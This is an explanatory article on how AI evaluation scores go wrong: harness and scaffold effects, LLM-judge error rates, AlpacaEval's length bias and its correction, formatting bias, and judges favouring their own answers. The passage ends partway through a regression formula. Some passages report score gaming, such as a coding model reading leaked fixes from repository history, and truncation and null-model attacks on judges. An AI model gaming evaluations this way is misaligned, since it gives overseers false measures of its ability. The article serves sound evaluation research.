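# Unreliable scorers, judges and test sets in AI evaluation

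## How an automated evaluation produces a score

An automated evaluation measures an AI system by giving it a fixed set of tasks and using software to grade the results. A published set of tasks with a grading method is called a benchmark. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers and the public read them as a record of how capable AI systems have become. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which produce text in reply to text, or agents. Agents are language models that other software connects to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that they can carry out multi-step jobs.

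Faults in an automated evaluation can make its scores wrong. A task may be impossible as written, the software that runs the system may hinder it or leak the answer, and the grader may pass bad work or fail good work. Some of these faults produce random error, which raises the score on some cases and lowers it on others, so the errors tend to cancel as cases are added. Others produce bias, which consistently shifts the score in one direction. Adding cases does not reduce bias, but it does make the biased score look more precise.

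### From one task to a ranking

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, illustrates the stages well because most of its parts are public. It consists of 500 bug reports and similar requests from twelve open-source Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a single task in detail. The model receives the text of the report and the project's code as it stood before a human programmer fixed the problem, but not the fix or the tests that will decide its grade. Some of those tests failed because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed, while the rest already passed and should still pass.

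The 500 tasks are the task set, which can contain errors before any model has run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from another programming benchmark, Terminal-Bench. If a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the tests check one particular location, an agent can do the job and still fail. This is bias, since every careful agent loses the same point. The choice of tasks can also make a score misleading. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that 12.3% drew their tasks only from data that was easy to obtain. Adding more tasks from the same data would not make such a benchmark more representative.

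The evaluation harness is the software that gives tasks to the system, runs it, and collects and scores its outputs. An agent also needs a scaffold, the program that supplies the model with instructions and tools and feeds the result of each action back to it. *SWE-bench Verified* describes the setup used by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers. The model receives a short prompt with the bug report and an instruction not to change the tests. It then takes one action at a time, such as running a command or editing a file, and sees the result. It works in a sealed environment with no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the project's history from after the bug report because it contains the human fix.

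The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench because its test environment apparently still contained the repository's later history, and the model read existing solutions from it. Smaller differences between harnesses are common. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used only 477 for GPT-5. Epoch AI calculates that its omissions could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects the actual effect to be far smaller.

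A model's score can also depend on which host the harness uses to reach it. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI ran several open models through different commercial hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. One model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% through some hosts and under 40% through others. Some hosts cut answers short or rejected requests, and for this experiment Epoch AI counted each such failure as a wrong answer, which it normally does not do. The spread therefore shows how much scores can vary when an evaluator doesn't check for these errors.

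The output may be a changed piece of code, a letter from A to D or a long conversation. The scorer turns it into a grade, and the harness averages the grades. An agent that succeeds on one attempt may fail on the next, so evaluators have to choose how to combine the results of repeated attempts. Anthropic points out that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row; its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 98%. A leaderboard then ranks systems by their averages, often without showing how much chance could have changed the order. Only 16.0% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

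### The same model in a different scaffold

Epoch AI also reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by up to 15. The comparison covered three scaffolds, and scores ranged from roughly 55% to 72%. The 11 and 15 points are the widest gaps for each model, so a typical change of scaffold may matter less. Still, with close to 500 tasks, chance alone moves a score in this range by a couple of points, so gaps this large are hard to attribute to chance.

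Brand and Denain give an older and wider gap. DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 33% of the tasks with Epoch AI's mid-2025 tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with a scaffold named Agentless. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits (the caps on how much text a model may read and write), and scores rose significantly. Its results from before and after the upgrade are therefore not comparable, although the benchmark has the same name.

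A figure such as "72% on SWE-bench Verified" thus depends on the model, the scaffold, the host, the tasks and the scorer. Evaluators can hold the scaffold fixed to compare models, and should give a model the best scaffold available if they want to know the most it can do. Epoch AI regards both approaches as legitimate, but the percentage alone doesn't show which one was used.

### Kinds of scorer

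The simplest and most common scorer checks for an exact match with an answer key. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of their grading. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it marks correct answers wrong when they take an unexpected form. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published computational results. One cause was that the scorer penalised "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". Other causes were vague instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Anthropic describes the changes together, so the separate effects of the scorer, tasks and scaffold are unknown.

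A harness can evaluate code by running it. Unit tests are small programs that each check one piece of behaviour, and they accept any solution that behaves correctly, however it is written. They check only the behaviour they exercise, and Brand and Denain warn that a patch can pass every test and still introduce a new bug. For agents that act on an external system, an end-state check inspects the state of that system after the agent finishes. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a successful booking, and the check looks for a reservation in the database instead of relying on the announcement.

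An answer key doesn't work for a summary, a piece of advice or a counselling conversation, because too many different answers are good to list them all. People can grade such answers, but they are slow and expensive, and some subjects need experts. Some evaluations therefore use a language model, called a judge, to do the grading. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of how consistent such judges are, traces the practice to Zheng and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that GPT-4's verdicts correlated well with human preferences in aggregate. According to the study, Zheng and colleagues also identified position bias, a preference for whichever answer appears in a given place, and verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers beyond what their quality warrants.

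A judge can score one answer at a time, usually against a rubric (a written list of criteria), or compare two answers and pick the better one. Comparison doesn't require a stable scale, but it introduces a risk of position bias, and the result measures a system only against a particular opponent. In Bean and colleagues' review, 17.1% of benchmarks used judges and 13.0% used human ratings. The reviewed papers end in 2024, so the share using judges may well be higher today. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, call judges the de facto standard for open-ended tasks.

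### Comparing verdicts with the truth

Suppose a judge grades 200 answers, of which 100 are known to be right and 100 wrong, and it passes 90% of the right ones and fails 70% of the wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use these rates as an illustration in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

| | Truly right | Truly wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 90 | 30 (false accepts) | 120 |
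| Judge fails | 10 (false rejects) | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The judge's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, here 90%. Its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails, here 70%. A system that is right half the time would get a published score of 120 out of 200, or 60%.

A lenient judge can also lower a score. If the system were right 90% of the time, the same judge would pass 162 of the 180 right answers and 6 of the 20 wrong ones, for a score of 84%. Lee and colleagues show that with these error rates the raw score overstates any true accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. The two systems' true accuracies differ by 40 points, but their scores differ by only 24. Grading 20,000 answers instead of 200 would not correct this distortion. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct it, provided those rates still hold for the new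 outputs.

The same table can describe an auditor, a tool that searches for faults. The cases of interest are now the wrong answers, and each "fail" counts as a finding. The auditor made 80 findings, of which 70 are real, so its precision is 87.5%. It found 70 of the 100 real faults, so its recall is 70%. Precision depends heavily on how common faults are. If only 20 of the 200 answers were wrong, the same error rates would yield 14 real findings and 18 false alarms, and precision would drop to 44% while recall stayed at 70%. Precision measured on a collection full of faults is therefore a poor guide to precision on a cleaner one.

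Many papers report only how often a judge agrees with a person. Raw agreement can mislead, since two raters who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If there are two labels and each rater uses them equally often, C is 0.5, and raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If both raters instead label 90% of cases "right", C rises to 0.82, and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. When 90% of the answers are right, a judge that passes everything agrees with the truth on 90% of cases but has a kappa of zero. In 1977 Landis and Koch proposed the label "substantial" for values from 0.61 to 0.80, but they based it only on personal opinion,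 so the kappa value is more useful than the label.

### Random error, bias and the number of cases

Epoch AI's work on GPQA-Diamond gives an example of random error. When its staff ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with different prompts and sampling settings, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much. A larger set of questions would reduce this variation.

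Judge bias behaves differently, and Zhu and colleagues put numbers on the contrast. They had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark with grades from 1 to 10, and had the same five models judge all the answers. They then split the variance of a model's final score (the square of its typical error) into four parts:

variance = S/n + G/(nm) + R/(nmK) + (J/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1)

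The benchmark has n questions, with m answers to each, and K judges drawn from a panel of T. S stands for differences between questions, G for differences between repeated answers, R for leftover noise, and J for differences between the judges' average grades. The S, G and R terms shrink as n grows, but the J term does not, because it doesn't contain n.

For GPT-5.2, with one answer per question and one judge, the three noise terms add up to about 0.016 and the judge term is 0.339. Ten times as many questions would cut the noise to 0.0016 but leave the judge term at 0.339. A judge that was equally strict with every model would preserve the ranking, but these judges were stricter with some models than with others, and three different models came first depending on which judge did the grading. The judge's effect on the ranking varies with the benchmark. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health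 conversations, four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges over the questions, so that their differences from the panel average cancel at no extra cost.

### Who checks the checker

Rotation cancels only the differences between judges. If all five overrate confident prose, the panel average overrates it too, and the formula treats that shared error as part of the model's true score. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and say the panel would need to be checked against people. In their experiment, the judges were also the models under test, and the average of the scores they gave was the standard of correctness.

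A scorer needs checking, whatever checks it needs checking too, and so on. The check is often the same kind of thing as what it checks. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most pipelines either take a judge's verdicts as truth or patch them with rules of thumb, such as asking several times and looking for consistency. Asking the same judge again can show that its verdicts vary, but it can't reveal a mistake the judge makes every time.

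Scorers are usually checked against a gold set, a collection of cases whose labels are treated as correct, mostly because people supplied them. This helps, but people make scoring mistakes too. When Bean and colleagues had two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers in their review, agreement averaged 0.524 on a measure related to kappa. They also used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for the first screening of 2,189 candidate papers. They checked its screening against a gold set of only 50 papers, on which it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 84%. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers vetted the tasks, with three separate opinions on each, but Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

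## AlpacaEval and the judge that preferred longer answers

Researchers at Stanford built AlpacaEval to track progress on Alpaca, an early open model for following instructions. The benchmark has 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. For each instruction, the tested model and a fixed baseline model both write an answer, and a judge compares the two without an answer key. In the version that became a popular leaderboard, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model that the judge rates equal to the baseline scores 50%.

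The designers randomised the order of the answers to guard against position bias, but they did not control for length. In their data, people showed a similar preference for longer answers, so a judge with the same preference could still predict human choices well. Those predictions are no longer reliable once developers start optimising for the score. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that after AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, models could exploit its uncontrolled biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

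### The same model with a different prompt

To measure the effect, Dubois and colleagues ran each model once with the standard prompt, once with an added request to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, and once with a request for as much detail as possible. The table gives the win rates for four of the six models, before and after the correction for length.

| Model | Concise prompt, % (raw → corrected) | Standard prompt, % (raw → corrected) | Verbose prompt, % (raw → corrected) |
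|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers varied by 41 points when only the prompt changed. Mixtral scored 2.6 points higher than Claude 2.1 when both used the standard prompt, but asking Claude 2.1 for detail put it 6 points ahead of standard Mixtral. Some of these differences may reflect real quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. The experiment includes no human ratings of the answers from the three prompts, so it can't separate quality from the judge's preference for length.

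### Setting the length term to zero

The correction asks what the win rate would have been if the two answers had been equally long. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for predicting a choice between two options, to the judge's past verdicts:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = logistic(M + L + D)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and zero becomes 50%. M is the judge's general preference for the tested model over the baseline. D reflects the difficulty of the particular instruction, because the baseline may be much stronger at, say, programming than at other tasks. L is the length term:

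L = φ × tanh(Δ / s)

Here Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off for large differences, so an extra hundred words have less effect when an answer is already much longer than the baseline's. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference when it compares this model with the baseline.

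The first stage of fitting estimates the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard together. The second stage fits the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so a new entry doesn't change the scores of older ones. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set L to zero, recompute the probability for each of the 805 instructions, and average the results.

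Suppose that on one instruction M is −0.4, D is 0 and L is +0.6. The sum is +0.2, which gives the model a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term L, the sum is −0.4 and the chance drops to 40%, so the model's lead came entirely from its longer answer.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's results under the three prompts were within 10 points of each other. Across the models, the relative spread between prompts fell from about 25% to 10%. The improvement looks smaller in percentage points for some models. Claude 2.1's range, for example, shrank only from 15.2 to 12.1 points.

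The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. An open model from Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight. Proprietary models generally rose and some open models fell, and Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open-model developers having exploited the length bias.

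Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from anonymous models. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The evidence that this improvement is real is moderate (p = 0.07). The researchers call the site a "silver standard" because its voters may also favour length and polish.

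### What the correction assumes

The regression treats the effect of length on the verdict as bias. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* gives a reason to doubt this. It divides the win rate into "desirability", which includes correctness and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which does. If a longer answer wins because it contains more useful information, setting L to zero removes credit the model deserved. The corrected score therefore estimates how the judge would choose between answers of equal length, which may not be what matters to a user who wants thorough answers.

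The estimate also depends on how length and quality vary together within one model's answers. If a model gives long answers only on subjects it handles well, the regression can attribute the effect of quality to length. If its answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, there are few equal-length comparisons, so the result depends on the assumed relationship between length and the judge's preference.

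A cheat could exploit this confusion. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. A naive version of the correction attributed the losses to length and raised the score to 25.9%. The published version penalises large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first. This reduced the score to 12.2%, still 8.5 points above the raw win rate.

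Two simpler corrections also had weaknesses. One averages a model's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones, but the same truncation attack still raised scores by 40.8 points. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. The attack raised its scores by only 3.6 points, but its results varied more between prompts and were no longer true win rates.

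Later in 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed that a cheat could exploit weaknesses other than length. Their "null models", which return the same uninformative answer to every instruction, could achieve high win rates even after the length correction.

### Twenty-one judges with almost no length preference

Two years later, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) reported in *Reliability without Validity* that the problem had almost disappeared. They tested 21 judges from nine providers, released between April 2024 (Mixtral 8x22B) and March 2026. For the length test, they used 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench answers for which human experts had already chosen a winner or declared a tie. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, with the same prompt and a temperature of zero to minimise randomness. They suppressed built-in reasoning in the models that had it.

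Norman and colleagues define verbosity bias as the Pearson correlation between the length difference (answer A minus answer B) and the judge's verdict. A correlation of 1 would mean that the verdict followed length perfectly, and 0 that it had no linear relation to length. GPT-4o-mini had the highest correlation of all the judges, at 0.0103. They caution that a different prompt or task could give a different result, but recommend that people who validate judges stop emphasizing verbosity bias when they use standard comparison prompts.

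These values are hard to reconcile with another result from the same experiment: the judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of the pairs where the experts had picked a winner. If experts tend to choose longer answers, a judge that usually agrees with them should too. For example, if the experts' choices correlated with length at 0.10, a judge that matched 85% of them, and whose mistakes had nothing to do with length, would show a correlation of about 0.07. By the same calculation, a judge with a correlation below 0.011 implies that the experts' choices correlate with length at less than 0.02, or else that the judge's mistakes lean towards shorter answers by just enough to cancel the effect.

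The MT-Bench experts may have been indifferent to length, unlike the people in AlpacaEval's data. Calculating the same correlation for the experts' votes would show whether they were. The comparison also matters because, if the better answers in MT-Bench tend to be longer, a perfect judge should show a positive correlation, and a correlation of zero would suggest a preference for brevity.

The correlations are also closer to zero than chance would normally make them. With 2,391 pairs, sampling error alone typically moves a correlation up or down by about 0.02. All 21 judges have correlations within about 0.01 of zero, and 18 of them are below 0.005. Because the judges graded the same pairs, their errors are not independent, so this clustering is less surprising than it would be in 21 separate experiments, but it is still a reason to check how the correlation was computed.

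A coding mistake could produce this pattern. If a judge always picks the longer answer and compares answers of 300 and 100 words, putting the longer one in position A gives a length difference of +200 and a verdict of A. Reversing the order gives −200 and B, so length and verdict still agree. But if the software keeps +200 for both orders while the verdict changes from A to B, the two runs cancel out. Every judge with stable preferences would then score close to zero, including one that always chose the longer answer. The published definition doesn't specify how the two orders were combined or what number a tie receives. It cites Dubois and colleagues as its model, but they fitted a regression and used no such correlation.

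This is a conjecture about the calculation, and the low values may be correct. Norman and colleagues attribute them to progress over two generations of models, but that explanation fits only part of their data. GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B came out within weeks of the AlpacaEval correction, and their correlations are already 0.003 and 0.008. According to Norman and colleagues, earlier studies attributed 20–40% of the variance in verdicts to style and length. Squaring a correlation gives the comparable figure, so a correlation of 0.01 corresponds to 0.01% of the variance, which would be a drop of more than a thousandfold. Norman and colleagues plan to release every individual verdict, which would let others compute the correlation separately for each order.

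### Padding an answer and cutting one short

Correlations on ordinary answers don't separate the effect of length from that of content, because longer answers usually also contain more. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built pairs of answers that should separate the two. The five judges, listed in the table below, are all in Norman and colleagues' group of judges too.

For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the five judges, elaborated on a base answer without adding new facts, raising the average length from 64 words to 178. An unbiased judge should call these pairs a tie, so the score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Another 25 pairs each had a full answer, averaging 485 words, and a copy that Soumik had cut at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer in these pairs is more complete.

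The truncated pairs are a control. A judge that rejects padded answers might simply favor short ones, in which case it would also choose the truncated copies. If it chooses the complete answers instead, it must be responding to content. The control is less informative about a judge that prefers padded answers, because such a judge would choose the complete answer whether it favors length or completeness.

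Soumik first reported that all five judges preferred the shorter answer in the expansion pairs, with scores from −0.20 to −0.76. A revised version withdrew this claim. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, and the first analysis had scored the verdicts by the answer's position instead of its length. When the verdicts were rescored by measured length, three judges preferred the longer answer.

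The two sets of scores can be combined to find how often the longer answer won when the expansion failed. Let x be the net number of votes for the longer answer in the 34 pairs where the expansion worked, and y the same count for the 16 pairs where it failed. The first version's score is (x − y)/50, and the revised score is (x + y)/50. For Llama 3.3 70B, scores of −0.20 and +0.44 give x = 6 and y = 16, so all 16 failed expansions lost to the longer original, perhaps because the expansions were incomplete.

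| Judge | First score | Revised score | Score on the 34 true expansions (calculated) | Chose the complete answer over a truncated one | Preference for markdown (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.12 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | +0.18 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.09 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.21 | 96% | +0.10 |
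| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.65 | 100% | +0.68 |

The calculated column is valid only if the revision rescored the original verdicts. Soumik describes the revision as a change in scoring, but some of the MT-Bench figures moved slightly between versions, so part of the experiment may have been rerun. If the calculation holds, most of the revised preference for longer answers comes from 16 pairs that didn't test padding. On the remaining 34, only Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the shorter answer is clearly larger than chance would produce. Claude Sonnet 4 also chose the complete answer in every truncated pair, so a general liking for short answers can't explain that preference.

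In Norman and colleagues' test, the correlation between answer length and Claude Sonnet 4's scores was 0.0035, but a single correlation can hide a judge's sensitivity to length. A judge that penalises padding and rewards completeness reacts strongly to length in both directions, and on ordinary answers the two reactions could partly cancel.

### Formatting

Soumik found a larger effect for style. Each test pair had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. In the first version, scores in favour of markdown ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, but the markdown answer was always in position A, so the scores included any preference for that position. After Soumik added a copy of each pair in the opposite order, the scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. GPT-4o had the lowest score, and the other four judges still preferred markdown by at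 least 0.40.

Preferring markdown could be sensible, since headings and lists can make an answer easier to read. The results by topic give this some support. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time in mathematics, where structure helps, but Claude had no preference in creative writing. Soumik and one volunteer also chose between the two formats in 30 of the pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs and one of them was the study's author. An evaluator can avoid the question by converting all answers to the same format before the judge sees them.

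### Smaller judges and padded wrong answers

The effect of length is clearer in small judges. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better, and had another model lengthen the worse one. They then measured how consistent the verdicts were from Qwen 3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba. On the hardest conversation pairs, consistency was 59%, compared with 84% when the researchers instead added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, so general instability explains only part of the drop.

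*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested padding in its crudest form, by repeating sentences from a good answer. The padded answer is longer and worse by construction, so the test needs no human labels. The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, chose the padded answer in 7.5% of English comparisons, 17.5% of Arabic and Swahili ones, and 25% of Hindi ones. Each language had only 40 such comparisons, all from ten original answers, so the English and Hindi rates represent just 3 and 10 verdicts.

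BabelJudge also combines accuracy, consistency and bias into one reliability score, but the formula penalises verbosity bias only when a judge chooses the padded answer more than half the time. As a result, Hindi has the best reliability score, 0.714, despite having the worst result for padding. KC reports a 23-point gap between Hindi and Swahili, but the published scores, 0.714 and 0.550, differ by 16 points.

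The small-judge results don't directly contradict Norman and colleagues, since large models may be better at recognising padding, and lengthened wrong answers are rarer in practice than in these tests. Switching on reasoning raised Qwen 3 4B's consistency on the hardest pairs from 59% to 72%. But Soumik found that asking for step-by-step analysis in the prompt moved most judges towards the longer answer: GPT-4o's score on the expansion pairs went from −0.04 to +0.26, and three of the other four judges moved the same way. Both results could be right, because a written analysis in the reply is not the same as built-in reasoning, and the judges differ in size. Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off, so their figures can't show whether it helps or harms a judge.

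## Judges that favour their own model family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers its own model wrote, beyond what their quality explains. Family preference is the same effect for answers from related models, such as two versions of Claude. An experimenter can pad an answer or strip out its formatting, but can't change which model wrote it while keeping everything else the same. Answers from two models differ in content, style and often quality, so a judge that picks its own model's answer may be favouring its own model, or the answer may be better.

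In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) had four language models judge 8,000 blind comparisons of definitions taken from five English dictionaries and from the models themselves. A model's preference for its own definitions reached 73.3 percentage points. This preference could come from bias, better definitions or both, and only an independent measure of each definition's quality could separate the two causes. The four judges agreed with one another only moderately (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.357). This is some evidence that quality isn't the whole explanation, because the other judges should also have picked definitions that were plainly better.

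### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave the best-known account of self-preference. In tests on news summaries, they found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. This suggests that a judge rates its own text higher because it recognises it. But they measured self-preference as the gap between a judge's scores for its own summaries and its scores for other models' summaries. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) object that such a gap can reflect a real lead in quality rather than bias.

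A rival explanation attributes the effect to familiarity rather than recognition. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes the cause as contested and cites Wataoka and colleagues, who argue that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to the model. A model's own output is usually predictable to it, so the judge would favour that output without identifying the author.

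*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests both explanations, familiarity and self-recognition, by comparing a judge's own outputs with other models' outputs at similar perplexity. A ratio above 1 means that the judge favours its own outputs. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but only 1.03 on HealthBench, a medical one. Familiarity therefore can't explain the whole effect on programming tasks. When judges recognised an output as their own, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 1.88. This is consistent with the recognition explanation, although the outputs a judge recognises may also be unusual in other ways.

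### When the judge's own answer is wrong

When tasks have known answers, it is easier to tell whether a judge prefers its own answers out of bias or because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and the programming benchmark MBPP+. Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, without being told which model wrote which answer, and could declare a tie.

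Much of the self-preference was justified. On MATH500, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct about 97% of the time. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three benchmarks.

Bias can be revealed only in cases where the judge's answer is wrong and the opponent's is right. Chen and colleagues call the share of these cases in which the judge still prefers its own answer its "harmful self-preference propensity". The table gives this share for some of the judges. In the two columns headed "verdict only", the judge gave its verdict without writing out reasoning.

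| Judge | MMLU, verdict only | MATH500, verdict only | MATH500, written reasoning | MATH500, long-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.1% | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.4% | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.0% | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.5% | 86.2% | not tested | not tested |

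Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer mistakes but defend them more often. On MATH500 this pattern comes mainly from Qwen, since the Llama rates hardly change with size. The 86.2% rate for Qwen2.5-72B is also uncertain. It is an unweighted average over seven opponents, and the rate was 100% against five of them but only 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. Most of those five are much weaker models that rarely solve a problem Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so the 100% rates against them probably come from a handful of cases.

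The harmful rates also seem to leave out ties, although the published formula includes them. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B chose its own answer over that of Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, in six of 500 comparisons (1.2%). Its harmful rate against Phi-3.5 is 57.9%, and the fraction with the smallest denominator that rounds to 57.9% is 11/19. If ties are left out, a judge that nearly always declares a tie can still have a high harmful rate.

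Written reasoning lowered the rate for all five judges in the table that were tested with it. The last column is harder to interpret because its judges are separate models, built by training Qwen and Llama models on DeepSeek-R1's output, and they judged their own answers instead of the original models' answers. The drop there may reflect the different training and the different mistakes as well as the longer reasoning.

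### Another model's mistake as a control

A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer about half the time, and Chen and colleagues' measure will count those guesses as harmful self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They kept the correct answer but replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. Self-preference is only the extra probability that the judge gives its own wrong answer compared with the other model's. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, judged these MATH500 problems poorly but didn't favour itself. It gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 32.9%, and other models' wrong answers 4.7 points more.

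Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, they attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. Results differ widely between judges, and one that ends up harder on itself than on others counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets judges that still favour themselves. On MMLU the average reduction works out at 93%, yet seven of the 11 judges still favoured their own mistakes by a statistically significant margin.

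The link with model size partly holds with the control in place. On MMLU, the excess for the Qwen2.5 models rose steadily from 2.8 points at the smallest size to 19.3 at the largest. Qwen2.5-72B also still had an excess of 20 points on MATH500, but that figure is based on only 20 wrong answers. Written reasoning looks less reliable as a remedy than it did in the original study. With the control in place, its effect was inconsistent, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more.

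The control reversed the result on news summaries, the task from Panickssery and colleagues' study. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than they gave other models' inferior summaries. This seems to contradict the recognition account, but it could be a product of the labels, because GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 favours its own family, it would label a GPT summary inferior only when it was especially bad, which would lower the scores GPT judges gave their own inferior summaries. Human labels would show whether this explains the reversal.

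### Human ratings and family preference

Most open-ended tasks have no answer key, so Spiliopoulou and colleagues used people as the standard. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, giving 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators rated each answer on six qualities, including helpfulness, completeness and conciseness, and the same nine models then judged the answers with the same rubric. A regression, leaving out smaller adjustments, splits each judge's score into parts:

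judge's score = leniency + b × human score + self-preference + family preference

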